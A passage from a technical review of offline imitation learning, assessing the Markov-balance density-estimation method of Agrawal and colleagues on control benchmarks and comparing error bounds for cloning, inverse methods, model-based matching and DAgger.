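summed over combinations of recorded states and actions, with a bonus for random policies. No reward and no planner are involved.

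Agrawal and colleagues first tested the method on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With the state space divided into a 15-by-15 grid, the method reached the expert's level with 50 demonstrations. They then used three tasks with continuous states and a few discrete actions: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and LunarLander. The learner received 1 to 15 demonstrations from a trained controller. They ran each learned policy 300 times and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different demonstrations.

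The baselines were cloning, ValueDICE, the energy-based method from the 2020 paper on strictly batch imitation, and three offline inverse methods (RCAL, AVRIL and DSFN). Agrawal and colleagues plot the average rewards and don't list exact scores. According to their description of the results:

| Task | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Expert level | Expert level |
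| CartPole | Close to expert level | Expert level |
| LunarLander | Below expert level | Close to expert level, well ahead of all baselines |

All the methods could match the expert given plenty of data, so the new method's advantage is in learning from very few demonstrations. The comparison may favour the new method, because its authors chose the kernel bandwidths that performed best. If they measured performance by reward in the simulator, the tuning used interaction with the environment, which is not allowed in this setting.

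In 2024, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the kernels with *normalising flows*, neural networks that represent a probability density by transforming a simple one step by step. They also added an ordinary cloning loss. The balance term became

$$\big[\log\hat M(s',a'\mid s,a)-\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')-\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]^2 .$$

This version handles continuous actions. With a single demonstration, it came close to the expert's performance on simulated robots including Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Cloning was a strong baseline, but its reward fell on Ant and Walker2d as training continued.

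In a further test on Walker2d, training on the balance term alone did only slightly better than training on the cloning loss alone. The best result came from combining them, with a weight of 1 on the cloning loss and 0.001 on the balance term, so the balance term seems to work mainly as a regulariser for behavioural cloning.

### Does density estimation avoid the sensitivity?

Solving the balance equation for the policy shows why its results resemble cloning. In a finite task, dividing the two estimates gives

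$$\frac{\hat M(s',a'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}=\frac{\eta(s,a,s',a')}{\eta(s,a,s')},$$

where $\eta$ again counts occurrences in the data. This is the share of visits to $s'$ on which the expert chose $a'$, counting only visits that came from $s$ and $a$. Cloning by counting uses all visits to $s'$. For an expert that reacts only to the current state, the restriction adds no information about the action and leaves fewer samples.

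With kernels, if both estimates smooth over next states in the same way and keep different actions apart, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(s,a)\,K(s'-s'_i)\,\mathbf 1[a'_i=a']}{\sum_i w_i(s,a)\,K(s'-s'_i)} .$$

This is a weighted vote among the actions that the expert took near $s'$. Such smoothing can help a lot with only one or three demonstrations, which may explain the good results. But the training objective still covers only recorded states, so it provides no information about how to return from a tilt that no demonstration contains. It also doesn't measure whether the learned policy keeps the system stable.

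Estimating densities also involves more variables than estimating a policy. With 10,000 samples and two bounded derivatives, the usual rates for noisy data give an error scale of 0.1 for a cart-and-pole policy and 0.22 for $P$. For a task with eight state variables, the error scales are 0.22 for the policy and 0.4 for $P$. In Walker2d, a clone predicts 6 action variables from 17 state variables, while $M$ relates 46 variables, the states and actions at two successive steps.

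The ratio can be more accurate than either density because both estimates use the same samples and some of their errors cancel. However, the errors of two separately trained flows may not cancel. If their log-densities have independent errors of 0.5, the difference is off by about 0.7, so the action probability is off by a factor of about 2.

The 2023 consistency theorem doesn't settle the question either. It requires independent samples from a smooth joint density, but deterministic dynamics put all the probability on a single next state, so no such density exists. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to many dimensions is still unsolved. Flows work better in practice, but the 2024 paper gives no bound on how much data they need.

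The benchmarks are also weak evidence about compounding error. Li and colleagues argue that the standard robot tasks have deterministic transitions and few starting states, which let a well-regularised cloned policy succeed from one demonstration. Good scores on these tasks don't show that a method can recover from unfamiliar states. On balance, density estimation makes a method sensitive to errors in the estimated densities instead of errors in the policy or the reward, and it may reduce the practical effect of estimation error when data are scarce.

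### Errors by available information

In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the matching error as each method measures it, so its values are not comparable between rows.

| The learner may use | Method | What it must estimate | How the error scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Cloning | The expert's policy | At most $\varepsilon H^2$ with discrete actions; exponential in $H$ in the worst case with continuous actions |
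| Demonstrations only | Inverse method | The policy or the dynamics, then a reward | No better than cloning in the worst case |
| Demonstrations only | Markov balance | Two transition densities, then the policy | No bound on execution error; density error grows with dimension |
| Demonstrations and other recordings | Matching inside a learned model | The dynamics and the expert's average costs | $H^2\times$ model error $+\;H\times$ sampling error |
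| Demonstrations and known dynamics | Inverse method with $d$ features | The expert's $d$ feature averages | Trajectory divergence of order $d/n$ in the best case; lost reward of order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Demonstrations and practice | Reward matching | The expert's average rewards, and the effects of its own actions | $\varepsilon H$ |
| Demonstrations, practice and expert answers | DAgger | The expert's actions in the learner's states | $\varepsilon uH$ |
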